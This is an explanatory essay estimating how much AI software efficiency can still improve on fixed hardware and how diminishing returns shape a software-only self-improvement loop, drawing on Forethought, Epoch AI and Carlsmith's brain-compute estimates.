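# How much AI software efficiency can still improve, and how returns fall near the limit

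## Software efficiency, its ceiling and the self-improvement loop

Software efficiency, in artificial intelligence, is how much performance a developer gets from each unit of physical computation. "Software" here includes the learning algorithm, the design of the neural network, the training data, the prompts, and the surrounding programs that let a model use tools, but not the chips. Developers have raised software efficiency steeply for more than a decade, and AI systems now do part of that work themselves. If they come to do all of it, they could keep improving AI without new chips for as long as the software has room to improve. Nobody knows how much room there is, though several people have tried to estimate it.

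Computation is usually measured in floating point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. Developers use FLOP for training and inference. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model to improve its outputs. Inference is running the finished model to do tasks such as answering a question or writing code.

If one model needs 1e24 FLOP of training (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) to score 80% on a test and a newer model needs only 1e23, software efficiency has risen by a factor of ten, which is one order of magnitude (OOM) or about 3.3 doublings. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is 2.8 OOMs in seven years, or a doubling about every nine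 months. This is a narrow measure, since it covers only how well a model predicts text. Inference, or running a trained model, also takes less computation than it did. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites OpenAI's finding that the computation needed to run an image recogniser of fixed quality fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017.

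Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by software efficiency. A developer who buys ten times as many chips and also makes the software ten times as efficient has a hundred times the effective compute, a gain of two OOMs. The developer can use an efficiency gain to train the old model for less, or to train a better one on the same budget. Forethought notes that developers are generally more excited by the better model, which is why software efficiency matters so much for capability.

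### The software-only loop and its returns

Full automation of AI research means that AI systems can replace every human researcher at an AI developer. Suppose a developer reaches this point and its stock of chips then stays fixed. In the software-only loop, the AI researchers double software efficiency, the same chips can then run twice as many of them, and the larger workforce looks for the next doubling.

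Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes the software loop from two others, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more of them. The software loop has the shortest delays, because training a new leading model takes about three months, by the paper's estimate, while building a new chip factory takes years. A software-only loop would therefore probably start first and run fastest.

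Diminishing returns counteract this, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. The returns parameter, r, measures the balance between the two effects. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input (all the research done so far) doubles. The Effective Altruism Forum post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives a looser version, in which r is 1 if doubling the researchers doubles efficiency and 2 if it quadruples efficiency. Forethought also counts improvements that make AI systems smarter rather than cheaper to run. An improvement of this kind counts as one doubling if it adds as much useful thinking as doubling efficiency would.

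With a given r, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The workforce has meanwhile doubled, so the time needed changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) ÷ 2. If the first doubling after full automation takes four months, the next ones go like this:

| r | Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | Length of successive doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
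| 2 | 1.4 times | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4 |
| 1 | 2 times | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 4, 8, 16, 32 |

Progress accelerates while r is above 1 and decelerates while r is below 1. At exactly 1 it is a steady exponential.

In the top row, every doubling takes about 41% more research than the last, yet it still arrives sooner. So the fact that ideas are getting harder to find does not by itself refute the loop, though people sometimes think it does. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues more generally that technological progress can speed up in calendar time even as further improvements demand more work, provided the capacity to do that work grows faster still.

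Software efficiency can still rise a lot when r is below 1. Forethought works through a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress is slowing, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in less than a year.

The best data for estimating r come from computer chess. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a paper from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, uses the public development record of the chess program Stockfish, in which developers measure the gain in playing strength from each update. It estimates r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a true value above 1 is quite possible. Its median estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem solver are all above 1, but each rests on a single average growth rate and none is statistically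 distinguishable from 1. The vision estimate also concerns training, and the reinforcement learning estimate concerns how much data a system needs, so neither measures quite the efficiency that determines how many AI researchers can run on a chip.

A deeper worry is that all of these numbers come from years when researchers had more chips every year, and AI research depends on experiments, which use chips. If the extra hardware caused much of the progress, r on fixed hardware is lower than the historical record suggests. But better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Forethought lowered its best guess from roughly 1 to 4 to 0.5 to 2 to account for the growth in hardware. That range straddles the threshold, and I don't think anyone has good enough evidence to settle whether r is above or below it.

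The loop does not yet sustain itself. In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Cunningham and colleagues found that each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score across many benchmarks, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for AI progress to accelerate on its own. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and rising. In a separate note for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), two of the same researchers list several bottlenecks that could cut an acceleration short, but say they cannot rule out a long and rapid one.

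Small-scale tests show sharply diminishing returns. In *CoEvoBench* (2026), AI agents tried to improve other AI systems over repeated rounds, and in most runs the first attempt captured most of the gain. The paper attributes this to the agents' poor use of feedback to make further improvements. The result is therefore evidence about the limits of today's AI agents more than about how much the software can still improve.

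### Why there must be a ceiling

The doubling times in the top row of the table (4, 2.8, 2, 1.4 months and so on) shrink fast enough that their infinite sum is only 13.7 months. Taken literally, a constant r of 2 therefore gives infinitely many doublings, and infinite software efficiency, within 14 months.

The equation behind this is short. Epoch AI writes the growth rate of software efficiency, A, as

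growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

where E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one moment (it is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way). The returns parameter r is λ/β. After full automation on fixed chips, research effort is proportional to efficiency, so E = cA, with c standing for the stock of computation. Substitute that in and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, which is the same as r being above 1, then the higher A gets, the faster it grows in percentage terms, and it reaches infinity at a finite date. That date is 1/((λ−β)g) after the start, where g is the growth rate at the start.

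Software efficiency cannot keep doubling forever, because no program could run an expert mind at human speed on a pocket calculator. Suppose the first AI system that matches an expert researcher needs 1e15 FLOP per second to think at human speed (the exact figure doesn't matter). Each doubling of efficiency halves that requirement. After 50 doublings, the system would need about one operation per second, and after 60, about one every 20 minutes. Merely reading a page of text at human speed takes more operations than that.

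A more general argument also shows that software efficiency has a limit. A given set of chips has finite memory, so it can hold only finitely many different programs. For any test and time limit, one of those programs scores at least as well as all the others, and no further research can find a better one for those chips. The argument doesn't show how far current software is from that limit.

The ceiling, sometimes called the effective limit, is the highest software efficiency attainable on given hardware. Headroom is the distance from current software efficiency to the ceiling, in OOMs. Forethought points out that r has to be zero at the ceiling, because further research cannot produce another doubling. So r cannot stay constant and must fall below 1 before efficiency reaches the ceiling. Each doubling then starts to take longer than the last, and the model no longer predicts that efficiency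 becomes infinite.

Individual pieces of software have ceilings too, and some are low. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a low-level program that carries out a calculation on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50% of the chip's capacity, its efficiency can at most double, a gain of 0.3 OOMs. Bottlenecks can have a similar effect. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes, each taking half the computation, and AI systems are good at improving only one of them. Even if they cut that process's computation to nothing, overall efficiency only doubles, and progress stalls until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Such a stall would look much like a ceiling, but it could end as soon as someone found a way to speed up the other process.

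### Three events that people call the end of the loop

When people say that the loop would "run out", they may mean that acceleration ends, that progress becomes slow, or that progress stops. These can happen at very different times. Acceleration ends when r falls to 1, and progress is fastest at that point because each doubling until then took less time than the one before. Progress becomes slow later, once a doubling takes longer than whatever threshold one chooses, and it stops only at the ceiling.

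In a made-up example, software efficiency keeps improving quickly for several doublings after acceleration ends. Suppose the headroom is 6 OOMs, or 20 doublings, and the first doubling again takes four months. Suppose also that r starts at 2 and falls by 0.1 with every doubling. Acceleration ends after ten doublings, halfway to the ceiling in OOMs, when a doubling takes about 17 days. The first sixteen doublings take just under two years in total and raise efficiency about 65,000-fold. The seventeenth takes nearly nine months and is the first to take longer than the initial doubling. The nineteenth takes some 60 years. The straight-line fall in r is arbitrary, and a different path would change all of these timings.

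Forethought observes that a more distant ceiling allows more total progress and also gives progress longer to accelerate, so its top speed is higher. In one scenario it describes, a rapid software-only loop slows after about 3 orders of magnitude of progress, and further large gains have to wait for better chips and more factories. In another, the loop runs for 6 or more orders of magnitude within months.

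Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how many OOMs remain and on how r falls along the way. Published estimates of the headroom run from about 2 OOMs to 16 or more. Even the people who produce these estimates are not very confident in them. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the author says the method was to ask various people how far efficiency could improve beyond the level of the brain and then have others review the guesses, and agrees that critics could fairly ask for a much wider range.

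## Choosing the quantity to measure and the starting point

Estimates of how much improvement remains range from 2 OOMs to 16, partly because people disagree about how good software can get and partly because they count different things. Anyone estimating how many OOMs remain has to choose a starting point and decide whether to count training efficiency or inference cost, whether to count extra capability or saved computation, whether to consider only the current kind of AI or any possible algorithm, and whether to include improvements that exist in principle but that researchers could not find with the chips they have.

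### Training efficiency or inference cost

Most estimates use training efficiency because researchers have better records of it, it determines how capable a model a developer can build, and it can be compared with the computation a human brain uses to learn. A reason to use inference efficiency instead is that it determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run.

An improvement in training efficiency or inference efficiency usually brings some improvement in the other. Training computation is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The computation needed to produce a token when the model runs depends mainly on the number of parameters. The Chinchilla paper (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion. So if better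 software cuts the training computation needed for some capability by a factor of four, the developer can halve both parameters and data, and the model then needs half as much computation to run. If the whole saving comes from a smaller model, it needs a quarter as much. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses this range, in which one order of magnitude (OOM) of training efficiency brings between half an OOM and one OOM of inference efficiency.

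People confuse training efficiency with inference efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) discusses three well-known estimates, all between 3x and 4x a year. Two are for training and the third is for inference, so they don't independently confirm a single trend, although they appear to. The essay attributes the inference figure mostly to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

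### Extra capability or saved computation

Upward headroom is how much more capability a fixed amount of computation could give. It is measured in OOMs by how much more computation today's software would need to reach that capability. Downward headroom is how much less computation a fixed capability could need. The two would be equal if new algorithms reduced computation by the same factor at every scale, but some of the most important algorithms reduce it by a larger factor at larger scales.

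Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models of two designs: the LSTM, a standard design for language models before 2017, and the Transformer, which nearly all current ones use. They measured each model's loss, or prediction error, subtracted the part that no model could remove, and fitted curves to the rest, with C standing for training computation:

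LSTM loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

At 1e22 FLOP, the curves give a loss of 1.33 for the LSTM and 0.78 for the Transformer. A Transformer needs only about 3e19 FLOP to reach 1.33, so counted downward the new design is worth a factor of 340, or 2.5 OOMs. An LSTM would need about 3e25 FLOP to reach 0.78, so counted upward the same invention is worth a factor of about 3,300, or 3.5 OOMs. The upward count is always larger by the ratio of the two exponents, here 0.093 ÷ 0.067, or 1.4. (These numbers extrapolate far beyond the LSTM experiments, which stopped at around 1e17 FLOP. At 1e17 the counts are 1.1 and 1.6.)

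Distillation is a more extreme case. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the ability of the larger BERT using 3% of the training computation. That is a gain of about 1.5 OOMs downward and none upward, because a model must be trained before it can be distilled. The downward gain also disappears if one counts the computation used to train BERT.

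Upward headroom matters more for the software-only loop because developers mostly use efficiency gains to build better models, which is why Forethought's range of 6 to 16 OOMs measures upward headroom. Downward headroom matters for regulation. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers a ban on training runs above a set amount of computation and observes that governments would have to keep lowering the limit as software improved. This kind of regulation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

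Downward headroom is also easier to bound. If a model took 1e28 FLOP to train, that computation cannot fall by more than 28 OOMs, because a reduction of 28 OOMs would leave a single operation. The real minimum must be far higher than one operation.

### Equivalent parallel copies

Models of the loop have to measure the benefit of smarter AI researchers and the benefit of more AI researchers on a single scale. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore uses a third unit, equivalent parallel copies. In this unit, a gain counts as one doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the old system.

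The paper then converts training efficiency into copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that one doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to about 1.7 doublings of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. The paper uses 2, so one OOM of training efficiency counts as about two OOMs of software, and a six-month doubling time for training efficiency becomes a three-month doubling time for software. The paper describes the assumptions behind this conversion as speculative. "10 OOMs" in one paper and "20 OOMs" in another could therefore describe the same limit, if the first measures training efficiency and the second measures software.

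With these exchange rates, the move from LSTMs to Transformers at 1e22 FLOP comes out as anything from 1.3 to 9 OOMs:

| What one counts | OOMs |
|---|---|
| Inference, saved computation | 1.3 to 2.5 |
| Training, saved computation | 2.5 |
| Training, extra capability | 3.5 |
| Equivalent parallel copies, extra capability | 6 to 9 |

Nobody worked out the exchange rates for this particular case, so the first and last rows are only illustrations.

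### Which algorithms count

The ceiling for the current paradigm (large neural networks that learn mostly from text) may be much lower than the ceiling for all possible algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that, apart from the well-tuned Transformer, changes to the core learning algorithm have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. Fitting software to particular chips also has a ceiling, as in the earlier kernel example. These limits could mean that the current paradigm has little room left to improve. The essay's author also expects a different paradigm that would need very little computation to reach human-level AI. If that is right, the headroom across all algorithms is enormous.

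One reason to limit the estimate to the current paradigm is that every measured rate of progress comes from it, and nobody has data on paradigms that haven't been invented. But automated researchers would have no reason to stay within it. An engineer estimating in 2016 how much further LSTMs could improve would have missed the 2.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude that came from abandoning them.

Limited compute for experiments may also keep researchers from finding some of the possible improvements. Suppose a developer's chips can complete one training run of 1e28 FLOP every three months. In a year, the developer could run 40,000 experiments of 1e24 FLOP, or only four at full scale. An idea that works well at 1e28 FLOP but does nothing at 1e24 is part of the headroom in principle, but the developer may never find it. Epoch AI also cites a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 and described many ideas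 that looked good in small tests but failed in large ones. A loop on fixed hardware could therefore stall many OOMs below the ceiling.

### Where the count starts

Forethought has published two estimates of the remaining efficiency improvement, using the same method. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that the first system to automate AI research fully takes 1e28 FLOP to train, and gets a range of 6 to 16 OOMs. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) starts from a hypothetical GPT-6 trained with 1e29 FLOP and gets 9 to 15. A developer that needs ten times the computation to reach the same point has software ten times less efficient, and so has one more OOM left to gain. This raises the midpoint of the range from 11 to 12.

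The second range is narrower because it uses a single figure of 5 OOMs for the gap between AI training and human learning, while the first uses 2 to 6 OOMs. The change does not reflect new knowledge about the gap. Both ranges add another 4 to 10 OOMs for improvements beyond human learning.

Counting from today instead of from full automation raises the number of OOMs again, because human and partly automated research will use up some of the headroom before then. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* adds 3 OOMs for this in the version of its model that starts earlier, giving a range of 9 to 19 OOMs. So 12 OOMs "from now" implies a lower ceiling than 12 OOMs "from full automation".

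### How fast training efficiency has risen

Measured rates show how quickly developers have been using up the headroom, but they vary widely. In the best-known study, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given performance in language modelling fell about 3x a year, and 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In 2025 a follow-up by Ho and colleagues, a study by Scher, and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used newer models. The latest measurement is in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026).

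| Estimate | Fall in training computation per year | OOMs per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3x | 0.5 | 1.5x to 64x |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | 3x | 0.5 | 2x to 40x |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | 6x | 0.8 | 2x to 50x |
| Scher (2025), median | 16x | 1.2 | 2x to 200x around an overall guess of 20x |
| Patel and Han, small models only | 1.57x | 0.2 | 1.49x to 1.65x |
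| Epoch AI, overall guess | 10x | 1.0 | 2x to 50x |

At 3x a year, 6 OOMs would last more than twelve years, and at 10x a year they would last six.

Differences in method explain some of the disagreement. Scher picked a level of capability and tracked how little computation later models needed to reach it. This measures catch-up, which distillation from stronger models can speed up. The method also relies on very few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training computation. Taken literally, that is an improvement of 5^12, or 244 million-fold, per year.

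The 2024 study instead fitted a statistical model on the assumption that every developer had equally good software on any given date. That assumption is false, and Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be as little as a ninth of the estimate. The estimates also miss much of the progress in post-training (the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length), because developers rarely publish how much computation those stages take. Epoch AI tries to include this progress in its guess of 10x a year.

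Patel and Han trained their own models rather than comparing ones that companies had already released. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a published collection of training text, then trained combinations of the two with up to 1e19 FLOP. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, better text gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplying these gives 44-fold, but upgrading both together gave only 1.57x a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Estimating headroom by multiplying separate possible improvements could overstate it in the same way.

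Patel and Han attribute their low total to using small models and easy tests, leaving out some kinds of improvement, and covering only pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. Their split between data and recipes agrees with Beren Millidge's earlier argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he also saw signs that changes to the algorithms themselves had begun to contribute more. If most of the gain comes from cleaning up a fixed stock of web text, that source of improvement will run out. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data, text that AI models write for training, can replace it.

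### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They first removed or replaced one component of a small Transformer at a time (a method called ablation) and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested changes, including the switch from LSTM to Transformer, gave a 7.9x gain, less than the 21.7x predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Adding generous estimates from other papers for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs (in which only part of the network works on each token) brought the total to 76x, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

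They found most of the missing factor by repeating the comparison at different scales. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with scale, from 7.9x to 29x within the range they tested. But a modern Transformer improved with scale at almost the same rate as one without the post-2017 components, so those components give roughly the same small gain at every scale. The Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and data also matters more at larger scales. It replaced an earlier rule that put too much of the budget into parameters.

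Extrapolated to 1.3e22 FLOP, their estimate of a typical notable training run in 2023, the combined gain is about 3,360x. The Transformer contributes 352x, Chinchilla 3.7x and everything else 2.6x. The Transformer and Chinchilla, whose gains depend on scale, together account for 3.1 of the 3.5 orders of magnitude, or 88%.

This result comes from small experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and the final runs took three days on eight graphics chips. The total depends heavily on the difference in slope between the two curves. Changing that difference by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss at 1e16 FLOP to its measured value, gives totals from 485x to 35,860x. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that better-tuned LSTMs might scale better than theirs did. The exact multiplier is therefore very uncertain, but the two scale-dependent inventions accounted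 for most of the gain in all these variations.

Because efficiency gains can vary with scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose developers train the same mixture-of-experts design every year with more computation and invent nothing. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, but its efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer stays at 2x.

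### What this implies for fixed hardware

On fixed hardware, developers lose the part of the efficiency gain that came from scaling up training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates this loss using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper. As training runs grew, efficiency rose 21,400-fold (4.3 OOMs) between 2017 and 2025, doubling every 7 months. At a constant 1e18 FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold (2.2 OOMs), doubling every 13 months, with almost all of the gain coming from the Transformer.

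*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* had already made a correction of about this size, based on image recognition. One estimate found that efficiency there doubled every 9 months, while another, which held capability fixed, found that it doubled every 16 months. The paper cut its estimate of r by the same ratio, from 3 to 1.7.

This weakens the historical case for a high ceiling, but it doesn't lower the ceiling itself, because the best possible program for a given set of chips doesn't depend on how earlier researchers made their gains. Someone who argues that software could plausibly gain another 4 orders of magnitude on fixed hardware, because it gained 4 in eight years, should start from about 2 instead. Even 2 assumes another invention as good as the Transformer.

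Forethought also gives an argument for raising the estimate. If different algorithms become useful at different scales, then full automation at 1e28 FLOP or more would open up a range that hardly anyone has explored, and past gains at 1e18 FLOP would be little help in estimating the gains available there. Mixture-of-experts designs may be an early example. Gundlach and colleagues credit them with a constant 2x gain, but one other study put the gain at 7x at 1e22 FLOP, another put it at 20x at 1e20 FLOP, and both found that it grew with scale.

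Better data may offer a way around the shortage of chips, because automated researchers could perhaps keep improving data and training tasks on the same hardware. Epoch AI notes that models improved over a recent year without much growth in training computation. Better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. Even so, the Epoch AI author now considers a self-accelerating software loop less likely than before. Gains from data may also shrink as models grow, since large models can learn from messy text that would waste a small model's capacity. For reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and has driven much of the recent progress, Forethought found no clean measurement of how the gains change with scale. It suspects the gains grow, because a model has to succeed at a task some of the time before there is anything to reward.

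## Measuring the gap between AI training and human learning

A person appears to need much less computation to learn to do AI research than developers use to train a leading AI model. If so, at least one learning algorithm is far more efficient than current ones, and AI software efficiency can still improve by at least the difference. This argument depends on how much computation a brain performs, which nobody can measure directly, but not on how fast or why software improved in the past.

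*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that the brain does the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP per second and that a person learns for 30 years, or about 1e9 seconds. Multiplying the two gives a human lifetime learning compute of about 1e24 FLOP. The choice of 30 years hardly matters, since stopping at 20 and leaving out sleep would together cut the total by a little more than half. The figure for the brain's FLOP per second could be wrong by a factor of 100 or more in either direction.

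### How much computation a brain performs

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith tried to estimate how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to do any mental task a brain can do. Carlsmith, whose academic background is in philosophy, wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts.

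An amount of computing power can be enough for a task without being necessary. In a shorter account, Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, he compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an existing bridge. That many bricks are enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer. He also includes learning new tasks among the things the computer must be able to do, so his figure covers the brain's learning as well as its performance, and it makes sense to multiply it by the length of a lifetime.

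Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to imitate the signals that brain cells send each other. The brain has about 1e11 neurons and 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another. On his preferred estimates, a neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 1e13 to 1e15 signals cross synapses each second. One FLOP per signal is enough for a simple model of a signal's effect, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated. That gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second. Modelling whether each neuron fires, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second per neuron, gives the same range. He thinks that learning plausibly fits within this range too, and that the brain's other signals, many of them slower, add little.

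Any of these inputs could be wrong. Several older estimates assumed that neurons fire 10 or 100 times a second, which would raise the total at least tenfold. Some researchers have imitated a single neuron with a deep neural network, and modelling a whole brain that way could need around 1e21 FLOP per second. But many neurons may do redundant work, and a computer then wouldn't need to copy each one. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more convincing.

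The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already roughly do, and scales up the computation required to the whole brain. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated that 1e9 calculations per second could replace the retina. The whole brain is 1e3 to 1e6 times bigger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion, which is all Moravec assumed, and recent neural networks that predict its output use 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP per second. For the visual cortex, Carlsmith starts with an image classifier that needs 1e10 FLOP per second to recognise ten images a second. He then makes what he calls "very made-up" guesses about what share of the visual cortex does comparable work, and how much more computation truly human-level recognition would take.

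The limit method combines the brain's power use, about 20 watts, with Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. An ideal computer running on 20 watts could do at most about 7e21 ordinary FLOP per second, or 1e19 with current circuit designs. This isn't a strict upper bound on the computation needed to match the brain, because the brain need not erase bits the way chips do.

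The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, thought the brain looked no better at this than a V100, a graphics chip that performs about 1e14 FLOP per second. The research group AI Impacts compared the brain with supercomputers and got a much higher estimate. Carlsmith did not check either estimate.

| Method | FLOP per second for the whole brain |
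|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 1e13 to 1e17 |
| Functional, from Moravec's retina estimate | 1e12 to 1e15 |
| Functional, from neural networks that imitate the retina | 1e16 to 1e20 |
| Functional, from the visual cortex | 1e13 to 3e17 |
| Limit | at most 1e19 to 7e21 |
| Communication, Christiano | 1e14 or less |
| Communication, AI Impacts | 1e16 to 3e17 |

Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 1e21 at under 10%. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. He considers the mechanistic range of 1e13 to 1e17 plausible, but it is not a confidence interval. Over a lifetime of learning, taken as 1e9 seconds, that range becomes 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP.

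### The gap in training computation

Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, had the largest training run with a published compute estimate, at about 5e26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. That is about 500 times the 1e24 FLOP estimated for human learning, a gap of 2.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Across the range of mechanistic estimates for the brain's compute, the gap runs from 0.7 to 4.7 OOMs.

Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the estimate for the brain. For Grok 3, the previous model, Epoch AI estimated the training computation from the training time, the available hardware and xAI's own statements. When a developer reveals too little for that, Epoch infers the computation from benchmark scores. This cruder method was off by an average factor of 2.2, or about 0.3 OOMs, when Epoch tested it on models whose computation it already knew.

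Developers have not published training computation figures for the leading models of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest run would have reached 2.5e27 FLOP by July 2026, a year after Grok 4 came out, and the gap between AI training and human learning would be 3.4 OOMs.

The largest training run does not necessarily show how efficient the best software is. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had used. But GPT-5, as mentioned earlier, did about as well with around a fifth of the computation, which puts the gap between GPT-5 and human learning at only 2 orders of magnitude.

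Forethought's gaps are larger because they come from hypothetical future training runs. Each column in the table below assumes a different figure for the brain.

| Training run | FLOP | Gap in OOMs if the brain does 1e13 FLOP per second | If 1e15 | If 1e17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | 3.3 | 1.3 | −0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 (speculative estimate) | 1.5e26 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
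| Forethought's first fully automated researcher | 1e28 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Forethought's hypothetical GPT-6 | 1e29 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

GPT-4 has the smallest gap in the table, but its software was not the most efficient. OpenAI used less computation to train it and got a weaker model. The gap in computation measures the gap in efficiency only if the AI system and the person end up equally capable. Grok 4 could not replace an AI researcher, and bringing it up to that level with the same software would have taken more than 5e26 FLOP. So 2.7 OOMs is too low an estimate of the efficiency gap for AI research, assuming that 1e24 FLOP is right for the brain.

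Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* avoids this problem by assuming a system that matches human researchers. It also assumes that each FLOP the system uses when running is as useful as a FLOP in an expert's brain, so the whole gap lies in training. The answer then depends on how much training compute the system needs, which nobody knows. The paper uses 1e28 FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the biggest developer could manage by the end of the decade, and describes the resulting estimate of a 4 OOM gap as "a very toy calculation".

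The other figure, 1e29, comes from Forethought's assumption that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 will be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Neither figure comes from an analysis of what it takes to automate research. If a run of 1e27 FLOP were enough to do so, the gap at that point would be 3 OOMs.

Forethought's range of 2 to 6 OOMs around its 1e28 estimate is also too narrow. As the table shows, Carlsmith's mechanistic range alone produces exactly that spread, so Forethought's range doesn't account for uncertainty about the size of the training run. If the run could be ten times larger or smaller, the range would be 1 to 7 OOMs.

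### The gap in data

People also learn from far less text. A child encounters up to about 100 million words by age 13. Someone who reads for two hours a day at 250 words a minute reads another 11 million a year, so even a devoted reader is unlikely to pass a billion by 30. At about three-quarters of a word per token, 100 million to a billion words is roughly 130 million to 1.3 billion tokens.

Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8e25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model from 2024. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that means about 15.6 trillion tokens. The gap in text between the model and a human is therefore 4.1 to 5.1 OOMs. In 2025, Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models, which widens the gap by another 0.4 OOMs.

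The gap in computation already includes the gap in data, so the two should not be added together. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* counts a human lifetime as about 1e9 data points, one per second, so a brain that does 1e15 FLOP per second uses 1e15 FLOP on each. Meta used 2.4e12 FLOP on each token to train Llama 3.1, about 400 times less. Meta therefore used 4.2 OOMs more data than a person gets and 2.6 OOMs less computation on each item, for 1.6 OOMs more computation overall. A developer could copy the human balance by using less data and more computation on each item. This would shrink the data gap, but training would take no less computation.

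Driving is a popular example of the data gap. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo needed for its self-driving cars. But the teenager has already spent sixteen years, or close to 90,000 waking hours, learning to see, move and predict what other people will do, so the 20 hours are more like the last stage of training a model than the whole of it.

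### Experiments with limited text

Researchers have begun to test how much a model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, gives entrants 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a smaller track. Much of the text is transcribed speech and children's books. The tests mostly cover grammar and language understanding. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt et al., 2023) reports that the winning entries, which used a design called LTG-BERT, outscored models trained on trillions of words.

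On those tests, the data gap is nearly gone. But telling a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one takes little knowledge of the world, and none of these small models could do a researcher's job. Part of their advantage also came from computation. In the 2024 contest, the organisers found that scores rose strongly with training computation even though everyone had the same amount of text. The 2025 rules limited entrants to ten passes through the data.

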